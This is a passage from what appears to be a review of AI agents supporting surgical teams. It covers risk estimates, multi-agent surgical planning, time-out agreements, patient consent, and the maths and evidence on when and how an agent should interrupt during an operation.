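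Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026), in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support*, ran 16 simulated boards at four hospitals in Denmark and Norway. Each hospital's team discussed the same 24 bowel cancer patients, some with the AID-SURG estimate and some without. In a rough check of the published decisions, the teams put the patient in a different risk group from the model in 12 of the 48 discussions with the estimate and 7 of the 48 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the counts give no sign that the teams simply copied the model. The teams might become less independent after a year of daily use, a concern several participants raised.

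One patient had a tumour that bled so much that she needed repeated transfusions. The model put her in the highest risk group, partly because of her severe anaemia, and many in the team began to doubt whether she should have surgery. Most of them changed their view after a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" The tumour was causing the anaemia, and removing it would stop the bleeding.

AID-SURG estimates how likely a patient is to die within a year of surgery, but the team in this case also needed to know the risk of not operating. A high figure may mean that the operation is too dangerous, or that the patient is very ill and needs it. An agent that advises on whether to operate should give both risks, or say that it knows only one. It should also show which risk factors the team can change before surgery, as one participant asked, because doctors can treat anaemia but not old age.

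A risk estimate may be most useful when it leads to specific preparation. Zealand University Hospital used the Danish model to assign about 1,000 patients to tailored plans, including exercise and nutrition. University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) reports fewer complications and an apparent saving of about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient. But the hospital did not assign patients to the new approach at random, and the exercise and nutrition may have helped regardless of who chose the patients. A registered trial, described in Veeva's *The AIDPRO CRC Trial*, compares surgeons' risk assessments with and without the AI, which should help separate the AI's effect from that of the exercise and nutrition. Another reason to wait for that trial is that Ismail Gögenur, who worked on both the hospital study and the simulation,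 founded and holds shares in the company that sells the meeting software used in the simulation.

### Dividing the plan among several agents

Choosing a procedure takes more than a risk figure. A surgeon planning to remove the gallbladder of a patient with heart disease may consult a cardiologist, an anaesthetist and the laboratory. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SURGENT*, imitate this with a group of agents, all running on one language model:

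1. A planner drafts the plan in three rounds. In each round the model suggests five possible next steps for every draft it has kept. An evaluator scores the results for how well they serve the purpose of the operation, safety, order, practicality and brevity, and keeps the best two.
2. The planner picks department agents to suit the patient, such as cardiology and anaesthesiology. Each searches the patient's long record for what matters to its specialty and writes a short recommendation.
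3. A laboratory agent picks out the abnormal results that matter most and looks up guidelines and research on them.
4. Another agent merges these contributions, the planner checks the result for conflicts and omissions, and a clinician reviews it.

The researchers tested the system on 530 anonymised hospital records covering care before, during and after surgery. It beat single models and other groups of agents on seven of eight measures. For example, it identified 93.1% of the diagnoses in the reference answers, against 89.7% for the next best system. That figure fell to 82.5% without the department agents and to 85.7% without the memory that retrieves old records, so the division of labour seems to help. In the test of warnings during surgery, the system caught about three quarters of the dangerous events, but a third of its warnings were false.

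These results provide little evidence about whether patients would do better. GPT-4o rated how feasible the surgical plans were, and a language model may reward a plan for sounding like the reference answer. The reference answer came from hospital records, so a better plan that differed from it could score lower. Five experts rated the agents' reasoning and teamwork about 4.6 out of 5, but the study did not compare the plans with surgeons' plans for the same patients, and nobody used the system in live care. The comparison models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and the newer models may gain less from being split into departments.

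When SURGENT agents consult one another, two of them may raise the same concern because of a single mistake in the model they share. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same concern raised independently by a cardiologist and an anaesthetist. The surgeon should see which fact in the record each recommendation rests on, and should not weigh a recommendation by how many agents agree with it.

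### What clinicians hoped for in two workshops

In *From Enhancing Individual to Team Capacities*, Cormi, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people, including surgeons, anaesthetists, engineers and sociologists, what they would want from generative AI or digital twins. Digital twins are computer models of a particular patient, organ or operating room that draw on real data. Each participant attended one of two three-hour workshops at a surgical innovation event in 2023. Nineteen discussed generative AI and fifteen discussed digital twins.

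The participants saw generative AI mainly as help for individuals. It could draft notes and letters or answer a patient's routine questions, but they wanted to restrict it to low-risk documents that a person checks. When one surgeon suggested that ChatGPT could choose the best surgical strategy, another replied that this was the surgeon's responsibility. They expected digital twins to be more useful to the team. A twin of the liver could show where the tumour and blood vessels lie and how the organ shifts as the surgeon handles it. Another could model blood flow to predict whether enough working liver would remain. The participants thought a twin was excessive for choosing instruments and preferred a simple list based on past use.

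The workshops' split between paperwork for AI and planning for digital twins probably has much to do with their date. In 2023, language models were much weaker, and participants could not agree on what "AI" and "digital twin" meant. AI does not always speed up paperwork, either. Rohatgi and Mathur cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot for preoperative assessment saved junior doctors documentation time on moderately complex patients, but not overall. The workshops' more lasting idea is that a team can plan better around something everyone can see. An agent could show the unusual duct on a shared three-dimensional image, so that the assistant and the scrub nurse learn about it along with the surgeon.

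### One minute at the time-out

The plan also has to tell each member of the team when the agent will speak and what its silence means. *Specialised Competencies and Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Care* (Raposo, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts briefing colleagues on AI signals and handing those signals over among a surgical team's communication skills. The review offers no tested script, so the proposal here rests on the broader evidence for structured conversations before surgery, such as the World Health Organization's checklist.

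The department should settle most of the rules in advance, so that the time-out covers only what the team must remember and what is different today. In the gallbladder operation, the surgeon might begin, "The scan suggests an extra duct on the right. The agent may interrupt me if it sees a third structure entering the gallbladder, or if it sees a clip applier before we've confirmed the critical view." The anaesthetist adds, "Blood results and allergies come to me." The surgeon agrees, then says, "If I say 'bleeding', the agent stays quiet until I say 'controlled', unless someone asks it a question. Its silence never means go ahead. If we don't have the view after twenty minutes of dissection, I want a reminder to discuss bailing out." The scrub nurse says, "I'll hold the clip applier until I hear 'view confirmed', unless you call bleeding." The circulating nurse says, "The agent's light is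 green. If it goes out, I'll say 'agent off'." The surgeon tells the assistant, "If that happens, we carry on, and the two of us check the view aloud as usual." The agent repeats the two reasons for interrupting, the word for silence and the time of the reminder.

The surgeon names only two reasons for interrupting because a long list would be hard to remember and would probably produce more useless warnings. The team has to know in advance which dangers are on the list, however the agent weighs a danger against the disruption of interrupting. Blood results go to the anaesthetist because the surgeon cannot act on them.

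The rule about when the agent should stay silent is the hardest to get right. A surgeon trying to stop bleeding does not need a comment on the critical view, but may clip the wrong structure in haste while the agent is silent. One team might turn off the voice but leave a coloured overlay on the screen. Another might allow a single short warning if the agent identifies the main bile duct between the jaws of the clip applier. Either could work if the team chooses before any bleeding starts.

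It is hard to decide in the middle of an operation when to stop trying for the critical view, so the reminder helps the team prepare for that decision beforehand, while things are calm. The twenty-minute figure is arbitrary, and the surgeon would adjust it to the patient. When the time is up, the agent only prompts a discussion, and the surgeon may have good reason to continue.

The plan for failure matters because a broken agent is silent, and so is a working agent with nothing to report. Smoke may cover the camera, or the network may drop. One person watches a status light that shows whether the agent is working, and if it fails, the team returns to the check it would have made without any software. Surgeons and assistants must keep checking the view aloud while the agent is running, or they will be out of practice when it fails.

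The minute this speech adds to each operation is a drawback, and people who hear it six times a day can start to treat it as a ritual. Hospitals could test in simulation whether it helps. After the time-out, an observer could ask each team member separately what the agent will do if an artery bleeds and whom it will tell about a blood result. If the answers differ, the team has gone through the agreement without reaching a shared understanding of it.

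### What the patient should know

The patient should hear about the agent when discussing the operation with the surgeon, not on the way into the operating room. The surgeon could explain that software will follow the operation and may warn the team, that it can be wrong, and that the surgeon makes the decisions. If a risk estimate influenced the plan, the patient should also learn what it predicts and which patients' data it is based on. Some clinicians in the Danish and Norwegian simulation thought that a risk group would help them explain a recommendation and motivate patients to exercise before surgery. The example of the bleeding patient shows why they would need to explain the number too.

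How much detail to give depends on the patient. A surgeon in the workshops pointed out that "not all patients want to know the details of their illness". Participants also wanted hospitals to log patients' questions to a chatbot so that clinicians could correct misunderstandings at the next visit. A sociologist worried that a realistic simulation could seem too precise, and that a patient who had seen one might sue if the surgeon departed from it and something went wrong. The surgeon can reduce that risk by presenting the simulation as a plan that may change once the anatomy is visible. Cormi and colleagues do not list any patients among the participants, so these are mostly professionals' guesses about what patients want.

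Research practice is a poor guide to consent for a live agent. The Periop ORACLE trial enrolled patients under a waiver of consent, but its researchers had no direct contact with them, and it did not restrict anyone's anaesthetic care. An agent that can interrupt the surgeon is much more involved in the patient's treatment, so there is a stronger case for telling the patient about it and letting them refuse.

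The patient should be asked about recording separately, because an agent can analyse live video without keeping it, and a patient might accept the agent but refuse the recording. Cormi and colleagues see promise in operating-room "black boxes", which record sound, video and the patient's vital signs together, for supporting the team and studying errors afterwards. Before agreeing to a recording, the patient should know who may watch it, how long the hospital will keep it, whether a company may train software on it, and whether the patient can get a copy after an injury. The staff need the same information because the microphones pick up their voices too. If the hospital's system cannot run without storing video, the patient cannot accept the agent and refuse the recording.

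## When the agent should speak during an operation

At the time-out, the team agrees which dangers justify an interruption. During the operation, the agent has to judge whether one of those dangers is present, and it will sometimes be wrong. An unprompted message may prevent an injury, but it always takes some of the team's attention. The agent should therefore speak when the harm a message is likely to prevent outweighs the distraction.

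### How often a warning would be right

Suppose, with invented figures, that surgical teams make a certain serious error in 1 of 200 operations. The agent detects 80% of these errors in time. It has a false alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it also warns in 5% of the operations where nothing is wrong. Over 10,000 operations, this would happen:

| | Operations | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 50 | 40 |
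| No error | 9,950 | about 498 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 538 |

Only 40 of the 538 warnings, or about 7%, are true. The team sits through about 13 interruptions for each true warning, so speaking pays only if the harm that a true warning averts is more than about 13 times the cost of one interruption. In symbols, the agent should speak if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the warning is true, *H* is the harm that a true warning averts, and *C* is the cost of interrupting. *H* is smaller than the harm of the error itself, because the surgeon may not act on the warning. If surgeons act on only half of the true warnings, the error has to be about 27 times as bad as an interruption.

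Catching more errors would help little compared with reducing false alarms, because nearly all operations are free of the error. If the agent caught every error but kept the same false alarm rate, 9% of its warnings would be true. If it still caught 80% of errors but cut its false alarm rate to 1%, 29% would be true, and a true warning would have to prevent only 3.5 times as much harm as each warning causes.

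Bile duct injury is even rarer, so only 1% to 5% of the example agent's warnings about it would be correct. That might still be acceptable, because an injury that can shorten a patient's life is probably more than a hundred times as bad as a few seconds' distraction.

The chance of a false warning also depends on how many checks the agent makes. The 5% in the example applies to a whole operation. If the agent instead made 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would give at least one false warning in 64% of harmless operations. The true figure would be lower because real checks are not independent, since the same lump of fat may cause the same error repeatedly. But a false alarm rate measured on single video frames is still a poor guide to how often an agent would interrupt an operation.

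### How false warnings weaken true ones

A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year with this agent would hear roughly eleven warnings. In almost half of all years, all of them would be false. The surgeon would learn that ignoring the agent is usually safe, and might then ignore a true warning. Alert fatigue develops this way even among careful people.

Patient monitors in hospitals already produce many false or unhelpful alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a study in which the staff of a children's intensive care unit recorded every alarm for a week. Of 2,176 alarms, 68% were false and another 26% resulted from staff handling the patient or equipment. Only 5.5% led to a change in treatment. An agent that combines several sources of data should do better, but it would start from a similar base rate.

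*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* attributes alarm fatigue to the number of alarms and the low share that are true. It adds that manufacturers deliberately set alarms to go off too easily. Researchers do not agree on how to measure fatigue and have not established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. A designer therefore cannot look up how many false warnings a team will tolerate.

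A false warning takes up the surgeon's time and also makes the surgeon less likely to act on later true warnings. If a surgeon acts on 90% of true warnings at first but on 45% after a year of mostly false warnings, the agent prevents half as much harm as before, although its accuracy has not changed. Designers should include this loss in *C*.

### Inferring what each person intends

An agent could avoid some false warnings, and catch some errors earlier, if it knew what people were about to do. Some errors happen because team members lack a shared mental model, a common understanding of the plan, the situation and who does what next. Seo, Shah and colleagues tested whether software could detect the lack of a shared model from people's behaviour in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (2021). Zenati, the heart surgeon who proposed the hybrid system, co-wrote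 the paper.

One of the two computer simulations concerned protamine. Heart surgery patients receive heparin, which stops the blood from clotting in the heart-lung machine. Once the patient is off the machine, an anaesthetist gives protamine to reverse the heparin. The anaesthetist should give it gradually over five to ten minutes, because some patients have a life-threatening reaction to it. But anaesthetists give heparin all at once, so a trainee may assume protamine is given the same way. The surgeon may not notice the mistake, because a sterile drape hides the trainee.

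In the simulation, the surgeon always expected a gradual dose, while the trainee planned a single rapid dose about half the time. Trainees with the right plan tended to talk to the surgeon more. The software used these patterns and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to infer which plan each person probably had in mind. If the two plans differed, it reported a misalignment.

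When the surgeon asked for protamine, just before the error could happen, the software caught 119 of the 155 misaligned runs (77%). But its accuracy over all 300 runs was only 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 runs where nothing was wrong (45%).

Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when the aim is to prevent life-threatening harm. That is reasonable if half of all trainees are about to give protamine too quickly. If only 1 in 200 were, fewer than 1 in 100 warnings would be correct, and the agent would still speak in almost half of all operations. A colleague who reminded every trainee to give protamine slowly would speak about twice as often and miss nobody. For such a short reminder, a fixed rule may be better than an agent.

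In the other simulation, a circulating nurse might misunderstand whether the scrub nurse wanted sutures or a scalpel. The software caught 76% of misunderstandings while the circulating nurse was still on the way. It caught 98.5% once it had the full record, but by then the nurse had already brought the wrong item. An agent often has to choose between speaking early on weak evidence and waiting for stronger evidence.

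### How the TIC algorithm decides when to speak

The 2021 software needed a ready-made description of how each person behaves. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) presents TIC (Task-time Interventions for Improving Collaboration), an algorithm that does not need this description and adds a rule for when to speak. In the paper's main example, a police officer and a firefighter have to repair a bridge together to reach people stranded by a flood. There are two bridges, and neither rescuer can see where the other is heading. If they choose different bridges, they waste time needed for the rescue. TIC can see the whole map and has to decide whether to tell them.

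It works in four steps:

1. **Learn how the team behaves.** From records of past tasks, the software learns two things about each person. One is π(*a* | *s*, *x*), the probability that the person takes action *a* in situation *s* when intending *x*, such as going to the north bridge. The other is *T*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*, *s*′), the probability that the person's intention changes from *x* to *x*′ after the team's actions *a* lead to a new situation *s*′. No camera can record an intention, so people label the intentions in some of the records. A method called Bayesian Team Imitation Learning (BTIL) then finds the patterns that best explain both the labelled and the unlabelled records. It does not assume that the team performed well.

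2. **Infer what each person intends now.** The software updates its estimate after every action, a procedure known as Bayesian filtering:

   *F*ₜ(*x*′) ∝ Σₓ *F*ₜ₋₁(*x*) × π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *x*) × *T*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ)

*F*ₜ(*x*′) is the probability that the person now intends *x*′. The sign ∝ means the software scales the results to add up to 1. If the firefighter turns north, the north bridge becomes more probable.

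3. **Compare the team's plans with the best ones.** The expected return *g*(*x* | *s*) is the total reward the software expects from situation *s* if the team members have the combination of intentions *x*. Later rewards count for somewhat less. The software takes the most probable combination, *x̂*, and calculates how far it falls short of the best:

   gap = max *g*(*x*′ | *s*) − *g*(*x̂* | *s*)

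4. **Speak if the gap is large enough.** TIC intervenes if

   gap > *c* + δ

   where *c* is the cost of an intervention and δ is an extra margin that designers can raise to reduce the number of messages. The message recommends the best combination of intentions.

A more cautious version also requires the probability of *x̂* to exceed a threshold θ, so the software stays silent when it is unsure what people intend.

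Comparing returns is better than checking whether people's plans match, which is what the 2021 software did. A surgeon and a trainee who both planned to give protamine rapidly would agree and still endanger the patient, while two nurses with different plans may be dividing the work sensibly.

Seo and colleagues tested TIC on four simulated tasks with artificial team members. It inferred their intentions correctly over 80% of the time in two tasks and about 60% of the time in the other two. With suitable settings, fairly few interventions improved the team's results in all four. But the artificial team members accepted every recommendation, and no variant of the rule was consistently best. The researchers suggest choosing the settings by simulating the real team. A hospital could do this before letting an agent speak in live operations.

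### The rule applied to protamine

Returning to protamine, suppose the agent starts with a 10% probability that the trainee plans a rapid dose. All figures in this example are invented. In any given minute, a trainee with the right plan speaks to the surgeon with a probability of 50%, and a trainee with the wrong plan with a probability of 20%. Three minutes then pass in silence. The agent calculates:

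- rapid dose: 0.10 × 0.8³ = 0.051
- gradual dose: 0.90 × 0.5³ = 0.113

When these are scaled to add up to 1, the probability of a rapid dose is 31%. The trainee then draws up the full dose in one syringe. Ninety percent of trainees with the wrong plan do this, but only 30% of those with the right plan do, so the probability of a rapid dose rises to 58%.

Suppose the expected return is 100 points if the trainee plans a gradual dose and 60 if the trainee plans a rapid one, a gap of 40. The cost *c* and the margin δ are both 5, so the agent speaks only if the gap is more than 10. The cautious variant also requires a probability above 70%. The last column shows a different rule, which multiplies the gap by the probability of a rapid dose and compares the result with 10.

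| Moment | Probability of a rapid dose | Basic TIC | Cautious TIC | Probability × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | silent | silent | 4: silent |
| After three silent minutes | 31% | silent | silent | 12.5: speaks |
| After the trainee fills the syringe | 58% | speaks | silent | 23: speaks |

Basic TIC stays silent at 31% because it treats the most probable intention as certain and so finds no gap. The cautious variant stays silent even when the trainee is more likely than not to make a dangerous mistake. Seo and colleagues also tried a variant that considers every possible intention, but it speaks only if more than half of the probability favours speaking, so here it would do the same as basic TIC.

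These rules suit tasks in which mistakes are common and moderately harmful, but not those in which they are rare and severe. In the example at the start of this section, a warning with a 7% chance of being true was worth giving if the harm was great enough, but none of these variants would have given it. A surgical agent should weight the gap by its probability, as in the last column. It would then need accurate probabilities, because an agent that estimated 31% when the true probability was 3% would interrupt far too often.

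### A coach tested with people

In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) built a coach on TIC and tested it in a randomised trial with 60 people recruited online, 30 in each group. Each participant played two computer games with a robot teammate, carrying heavy boxes to a truck in one and rescuing people from a flood in the other. The teammates could see only part of the map and could not communicate. When the coach detected a mismatch, it paused the game and suggested what to do, and the participant clicked a button to continue.

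| Game | Score with the coach | Score without it | Average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (150 minus the time taken) | 90.8 | 78.6 | 3.9 |
| Flood (people rescued, out of 7) | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the box score already includes a one-point penalty for each intervention. The coach helped even though its model of human players was rough. When the researchers gave the model an intention and let it play, it carried it out 79% of the time in the box game and 58% in the flood game.

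Participants rated the coach 3.8 out of 5 in the box game and 3.3 in the flood game, where favourable ratings of its timing did not outnumber unfavourable ones. One participant in the flood game complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves. Late advice may be hard to avoid. Seo and colleagues point out that a player carrying a box is almost always heading for the truck, whereas a player with empty hands might be heading for any of the boxes. Similarly, an agent can be fairly sure what a surgeon intends once the jaws of the clip applier are around a duct, but by then it has little time left to warn.

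The trial is stronger evidence for the coach as a whole than for its timing rule. The coach could see the entire map and the players could not, so almost any sensible suggestion might have helped. To test the timing, researchers would have to compare TIC with a coach that gave the same kind of advice at fixed or random moments. The pause also gave the coach an advantage it would not have in surgery, where an artery can keep bleeding while the surgeon considers a suggestion.

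### From a two-player game to an operating room

TIC assumes that the software sees everything relevant to the task except people's intentions. But in an operating room, the anaesthetist may hear a blood result over the phone, and an agent that didn't hear the call could mistake a sensible change of plan for an error.

Seo and colleagues designed TIC mainly for teams of equals, but a surgical team has a leader who may change the plan. Suppose the surgeon decides to remove only part of an inflamed gallbladder while the scrub nurse is still preparing for a complete removal. TIC would look for the combination of plans it calculates to be best, and might recommend that the surgeon return to the original plan. A surgical agent should normally accept the surgeon's decision and tell the nurse about the change. If the decision itself is dangerous, the agent needs a reason to challenge it beyond the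 mismatch between the surgeon's and nurse's plans.

Surgical teams are also larger than the pairs in the *Socratic* trial. In *Dynamic patterns of communication and workload during cardiac surgery*, Wietzorrek, Craenen and colleagues (2026) recorded 24 heart operations at a Dutch hospital, with 7 to 14 people in the room. If each person has five possible intentions, there are 25 combinations for two people and 390,625 for eight. TIC can infer each person's intention separately, but it must still search the combinations for the best one. Designers could reduce this search by modelling only the people who must coordinate at a given step, such as the surgeon and the perfusionist as they start the heart-lung machine.

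Those 24 operations also involved 72 different core team members, so an agent might rarely see the same team twice and would have to learn from few recordings of any one group. *From Multimodal Observation to Interpretable Suggestions* (De Luca and Varni, 2026) addresses this shortage with a compact model of who interacts with whom over time. The model improved predictions of several aspects of teamwork, though the procedures were simulated.

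The games also had an obvious score. To compare two surgical plans, TIC needs a figure for how many extra minutes of surgery are worth a slightly lower risk of a bile leak, and nobody has agreed on one. The hospital would have to choose the figure, and surgeons should be able to see and dispute it.

Finally, TIC uses the same cost for every interruption during a task. In the flood game, the researchers set the cost to zero, reasoning that a small delay is justified if it helps save lives. In surgery, the interruption itself could put a life at risk, and a message that is harmless while the surgeon closes the skin may be dangerous while the surgeon stitches an artery. The agent therefore needs to estimate the cost of speaking at each moment.

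### Measuring how busy people are

One approach is to measure each person's cognitive workload, the share of attention and working memory the task uses. Researchers often estimate it from heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under stress.

Zenati, Leissner and Zorca (2019), in *First reported use of team cognitive workload for root cause analysis*, describe the error in the protamine case from Zenati's slides as a near miss and attribute the senior anaesthetist's overload to a distraction. Seo and colleagues (2021) add that a trainee gave the drug too fast despite the senior anaesthetist's supervision. The heart monitor may therefore have detected that the senior anaesthetist was too busy to supervise.

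This case complicates the rule that an agent should leave busy people alone, because an agent following that rule would have said nothing to the supervisor when the trainee most needed checking. A high workload reading is a reason not to interrupt, but it can also be evidence that an error is more likely. We cannot tell from this case how much more likely, because it does not include the many times when an anaesthetist was overloaded and nothing went wrong.

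Arney, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Source, Interoperable Architecture for Generating Real-Time Surgical Team Cognitive Alerts*, built a prototype that collects such readings live. They wanted to give alarm systems more context, so that useless alarms would not distract the team at the hardest moments. They planned to divide the readings into thirds and rate the load of each of four team members as 1, 2 or 3. The system would issue a team alert if the ratings added up to 7 or more, or if two people were rated 3.

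That rule would probably produce a great many alerts. If each person spent a third of the time at each level, independently of the others, the total would reach 7 about 81% of the time. The second condition adds nothing, because two people at level 3 bring the total to at least 8 even when the other two are at level 1. Arney and colleagues said that the alerts were still under development and that they had not yet validated the workload estimates. The example shows why designers should calculate how often a rule will trigger before they install it.

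The sensors also have limits. According to *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, AI models estimate a surgeon's workload from bodily signals with 65% to 79% accuracy. Heart-rate variability does not show what is causing the workload, and it is also affected by caffeine, exercise and even talking. In the Dutch study, perfusionists' readings were highest while they assembled and took apart the heart-lung machine, which is partly physical work. Some anaesthetists agreed to be filmed but refused to wear a monitor.

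Heart-rate measures are also slow. The ratio that Arney and colleagues planned to use needs at least a minute of data, and Wietzorrek and colleagues averaged over five minutes. A sensor may therefore detect sustained strain in a surgeon, but not an artery that began to bleed ten seconds ago. For sudden changes, the agent would do better to rely on the video, the instrument in the surgeon's hand, or an agreed word such as "bleeding".

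### What an interruption costs a surgeon

Zenati's argument that an interruption wipes out working memory is plausible, since *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* says working memory lasts only about 20 seconds without rehearsal. But experiments have not consistently found that interruptions harm performance. In *Intraoperative dynamics of workflow disruptions and surgeons' technical performance failures*, surgeons performed a simulated vertebroplasty, an operation that stabilises a broken vertebra with cement. They were no more likely to make a technical mistake immediately after a disruption, whatever its source, length or severity. The paper also cites an experiment in which pager calls did not affect performance in simulated gallbladder removal.

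*Impact of Acoustic and Interactive Disruptive Factors during Robot-Assisted Surgery* reports a different result from 42 surgeons who did exercises on a robotic surgery simulator. In a basic exercise, a disruption that required a response slowed them and lowered their scores. In an advanced exercise, noise alone had no significant effect. Because the exercises differed, the study cannot establish that interaction does more harm than noise. Still, a message that needs a reply seems likely to impair surgeons' performance more than a sound they can ignore, and an agent's warning is useful only if they do not ignore it.

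These experiments measured technical performance on a simulator, so they would probably not show whether a surgeon who handled the instruments perfectly forgot to tell the anaesthetist something ten minutes later. They therefore give some reassurance about brief messages during routine work, but less about messages that arrive while the surgeon is weighing a decision.

Surgeons' own impressions are not a reliable measure either. *A distractions capture tool for cardiac surgery and lung transplantation* reported 1,089 distractions in 62 heart operations, nearly six an hour, and surgeons were aware of only 21% of them. The surgeons may have shut out irrelevant noise, or it may have affected them without their noticing. Ringing phones and conversations unrelated to the patient were among the most common distractions. Before adding an agent, a hospital could silence some of the phones to offset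 the interruptions from the agent's messages.

### Quiet phases, and the objection to them

In 1981 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from nonessential conversation and activities during critical phases of flight, including most flying below 10,000 feet. Some researchers want a similar rule for surgery. *A Quantitative Analysis of Intraoperative Distractions and When They Occur* found that in general surgery, the staff at the table faced the most disruption while the surgeon was removing a section of bowel or joining the ends. The surgeon must then decide where to cut and whether the remaining bowel has enough blood supply.

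Members of a surgical team are busy at different times, unlike pilots, who land the plane together. *Is the "sterile cockpit" concept applicable to cardiovascular surgery* (Wadhera, Parker and colleagues, 2010) measured workload in heart surgery and found that its timing varied widely between roles. Wietzorrek and colleagues found the same 16 years later. Surgeons had higher peaks in workload than perfusionists during the repair of the heart, but perfusionists had the higher workload while the surgeon opened the chest. A quiet phase set by the surgeon's workload could therefore allow interruptions while the perfusionist is busy.

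Wadhera and colleagues instead chose eight critical events during the use of the heart-lung machine and introduced standard wording for each. Communication breakdowns fell from 11.5 per operation in the 18 operations before the change to 7.3 in the 16 afterwards. Exchanges rose from 35 to 47 per operation, although that increase could be due to chance. Breakdowns therefore fell from about one for every three exchanges to one for every six. This small before-and-after study suggests that teams need clearer communication more than silence at critical moments.

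The Dutch recordings support the same conclusion. Teams talked about the patient most often while connecting or disconnecting the heart-lung machine, and phases with more of this talk tended to be shorter, though simple cases may account for part of that link. But when colleagues chatted more about unrelated things, those not taking part had a higher workload. People chatted less when they were busy themselves, but the researchers saw no sign that they did so when a colleague was busy. Zenati's slides report a more encouraging pattern from another group of heart operations, in which the room was quietest during the steps when the surgeon's heart rate was highest.

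The aviation rule bars only nonessential activity, so an agent following it could still give essential warnings during a quiet phase. This answers the main objection to a quiet phase, which is that warnings matter most during critical steps. A surgeon who is about to clip the main bile duct by mistake is probably concentrating hard, but an agent that stayed silent for that reason would withhold its most valuable warning.

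The inequality from the start of this section can separate the messages that should get through from those that should not. During a critical step, the cost of interrupting rises for every message, but the harm averted rises only for a few. With invented figures:

| Message | Moment | Cost of interrupting | Harm averted if the message is true | Speak if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
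| The main duct may be in the clip | clipping | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| A stitch may be too loose | stitching an artery | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| The operation may overrun | clipping | 20 | 10 | never |
| The operation may overrun | closing the skin | 2 | 10 | 20% |

An agent that followed this table would need less confidence to give a grave warning during clipping than a trivial one during closure. Its grave warnings would therefore be wrong more often, and the team should know in advance that many of them will be false. Otherwise surgeons may judge the agent by its error rate and stop listening.

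Many true messages can wait. If interrupting the surgeon with a laboratory result would do 20 units of harm now but only 2 in ten minutes, the agent should wait unless the delay itself would do more than 18 units of harm. While it waits, it should keep checking whether the message has become urgent and whether someone else has already passed it on.

The best time to warn of a foreseeable danger is often just before the critical step. If the agent doubts the anatomy, it can say so while the scrub nurse still holds the clip applier and the surgeon is free to look again. The evidence may be weaker then than after the clip is in place, but the interruption is less disruptive and the surgeon has more time to act. The agent can therefore speak with less certainty before the step, but should need stronger evidence to repeat the warning after the surgeon has looked again and decided to go ahead.

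## How the agent should speak, and to whom

Suppose a surgeon is about to clip what looks like the cystic duct, and the agent detects a third structure entering the gallbladder. It could speak aloud, outline the structure on the surgeon's screen, put text on a monitor across the room, or send a message to one person's earpiece. It also has to decide whether to address the surgeon or the whole team, and use words a busy person can understand in a second or two. Even a correct, well-timed warning fails if nobody notices it or the surgeon has to ask what it means.

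### Voice, overlay, side screen or private message

| Channel | What it demands | How it fails | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech aloud | everyone's ears | noise drowns it, or it drowns out a colleague | urgent news |
| Overlay on the surgical image | eyes that are already on the image | it hides tissue, sits in the wrong place or goes unnoticed | showing where something is |
| Side screen | a look away from the patient | nobody looks | trends, lists and past messages |
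| Message to an earpiece or headset | one person's ears or eyes | that person misses it and nobody else can step in | matters that concern one role |

None of these channels occupies the surgeon's hands unless the agent expects the surgeon to press something in reply, which it should not.

Speech leaves the eyes free, but operating rooms are noisy. Hughes, Manojlovich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 225 staff at an American hospital for *Noise, Hearing, and Communication in the Operating Room*. About 80% reported difficulty hearing during operations, including two thirds of those with no known hearing loss. Only 16% of those invited replied, and people who struggle to hear were probably more likely to reply. Still, the causes they named, such as suction, drills, music and alarms, would also make an agent's voice harder to hear. Some respondents missed being able to lip-read because of masks,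 and staff could not lip-read an agent either.

*Impact of environmental factors on operative team performance* found an average noise level of 56.8 decibels across the studies it reviewed, with an average maximum of 89.3. Ordinary conversation is around 60 decibels, so a spoken warning would usually be audible, but a drill could drown it out. *Workflow-dependent noise peaks and exposure assessment in operating rooms* argues that averages hide short critical moments when several tasks overlap. Designers should therefore test the agent's voice with the suction and the drill running.

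Headphones are not an easy solution. In *Failed Attempt to Recommend Noise Cancelling Headphones for Knee Arthroplasty Surgeons*, surgeons, assistants and scrub nurses noticed no benefit from wearing them during knee replacements, and every group seemed to hear less clearly. These were industrial headphones, and ones designed for surgery might work better. An earpiece in only one ear would at least block less of what colleagues say.

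An overlay can show a location that would take too long to describe. But a semi-transparent picture of an internal organ can seem to float above the tissue, which misleads the surgeon about its depth (Zachmann, Haddawy and colleagues, 2026, *Extended Reality for Enhancing Surgery*). An outline that lags a few millimetres behind moving tissue could also mark the wrong tube.

For the third structure, the agent could combine speech with an outline on the screen. A short spoken phrase would get the surgeon's attention, which an outline alone might not, and the outline would show where to look. The outline would disappear once the surgeon had looked. Using both takes more of the surgeon's attention than either alone, so the agent should reserve the combination for serious dangers. If the surgeon is trying to stop bleeding, any overlay should disappear at once, as Zachmann and colleagues suggest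 for emergencies in general.

### How a voice agent works

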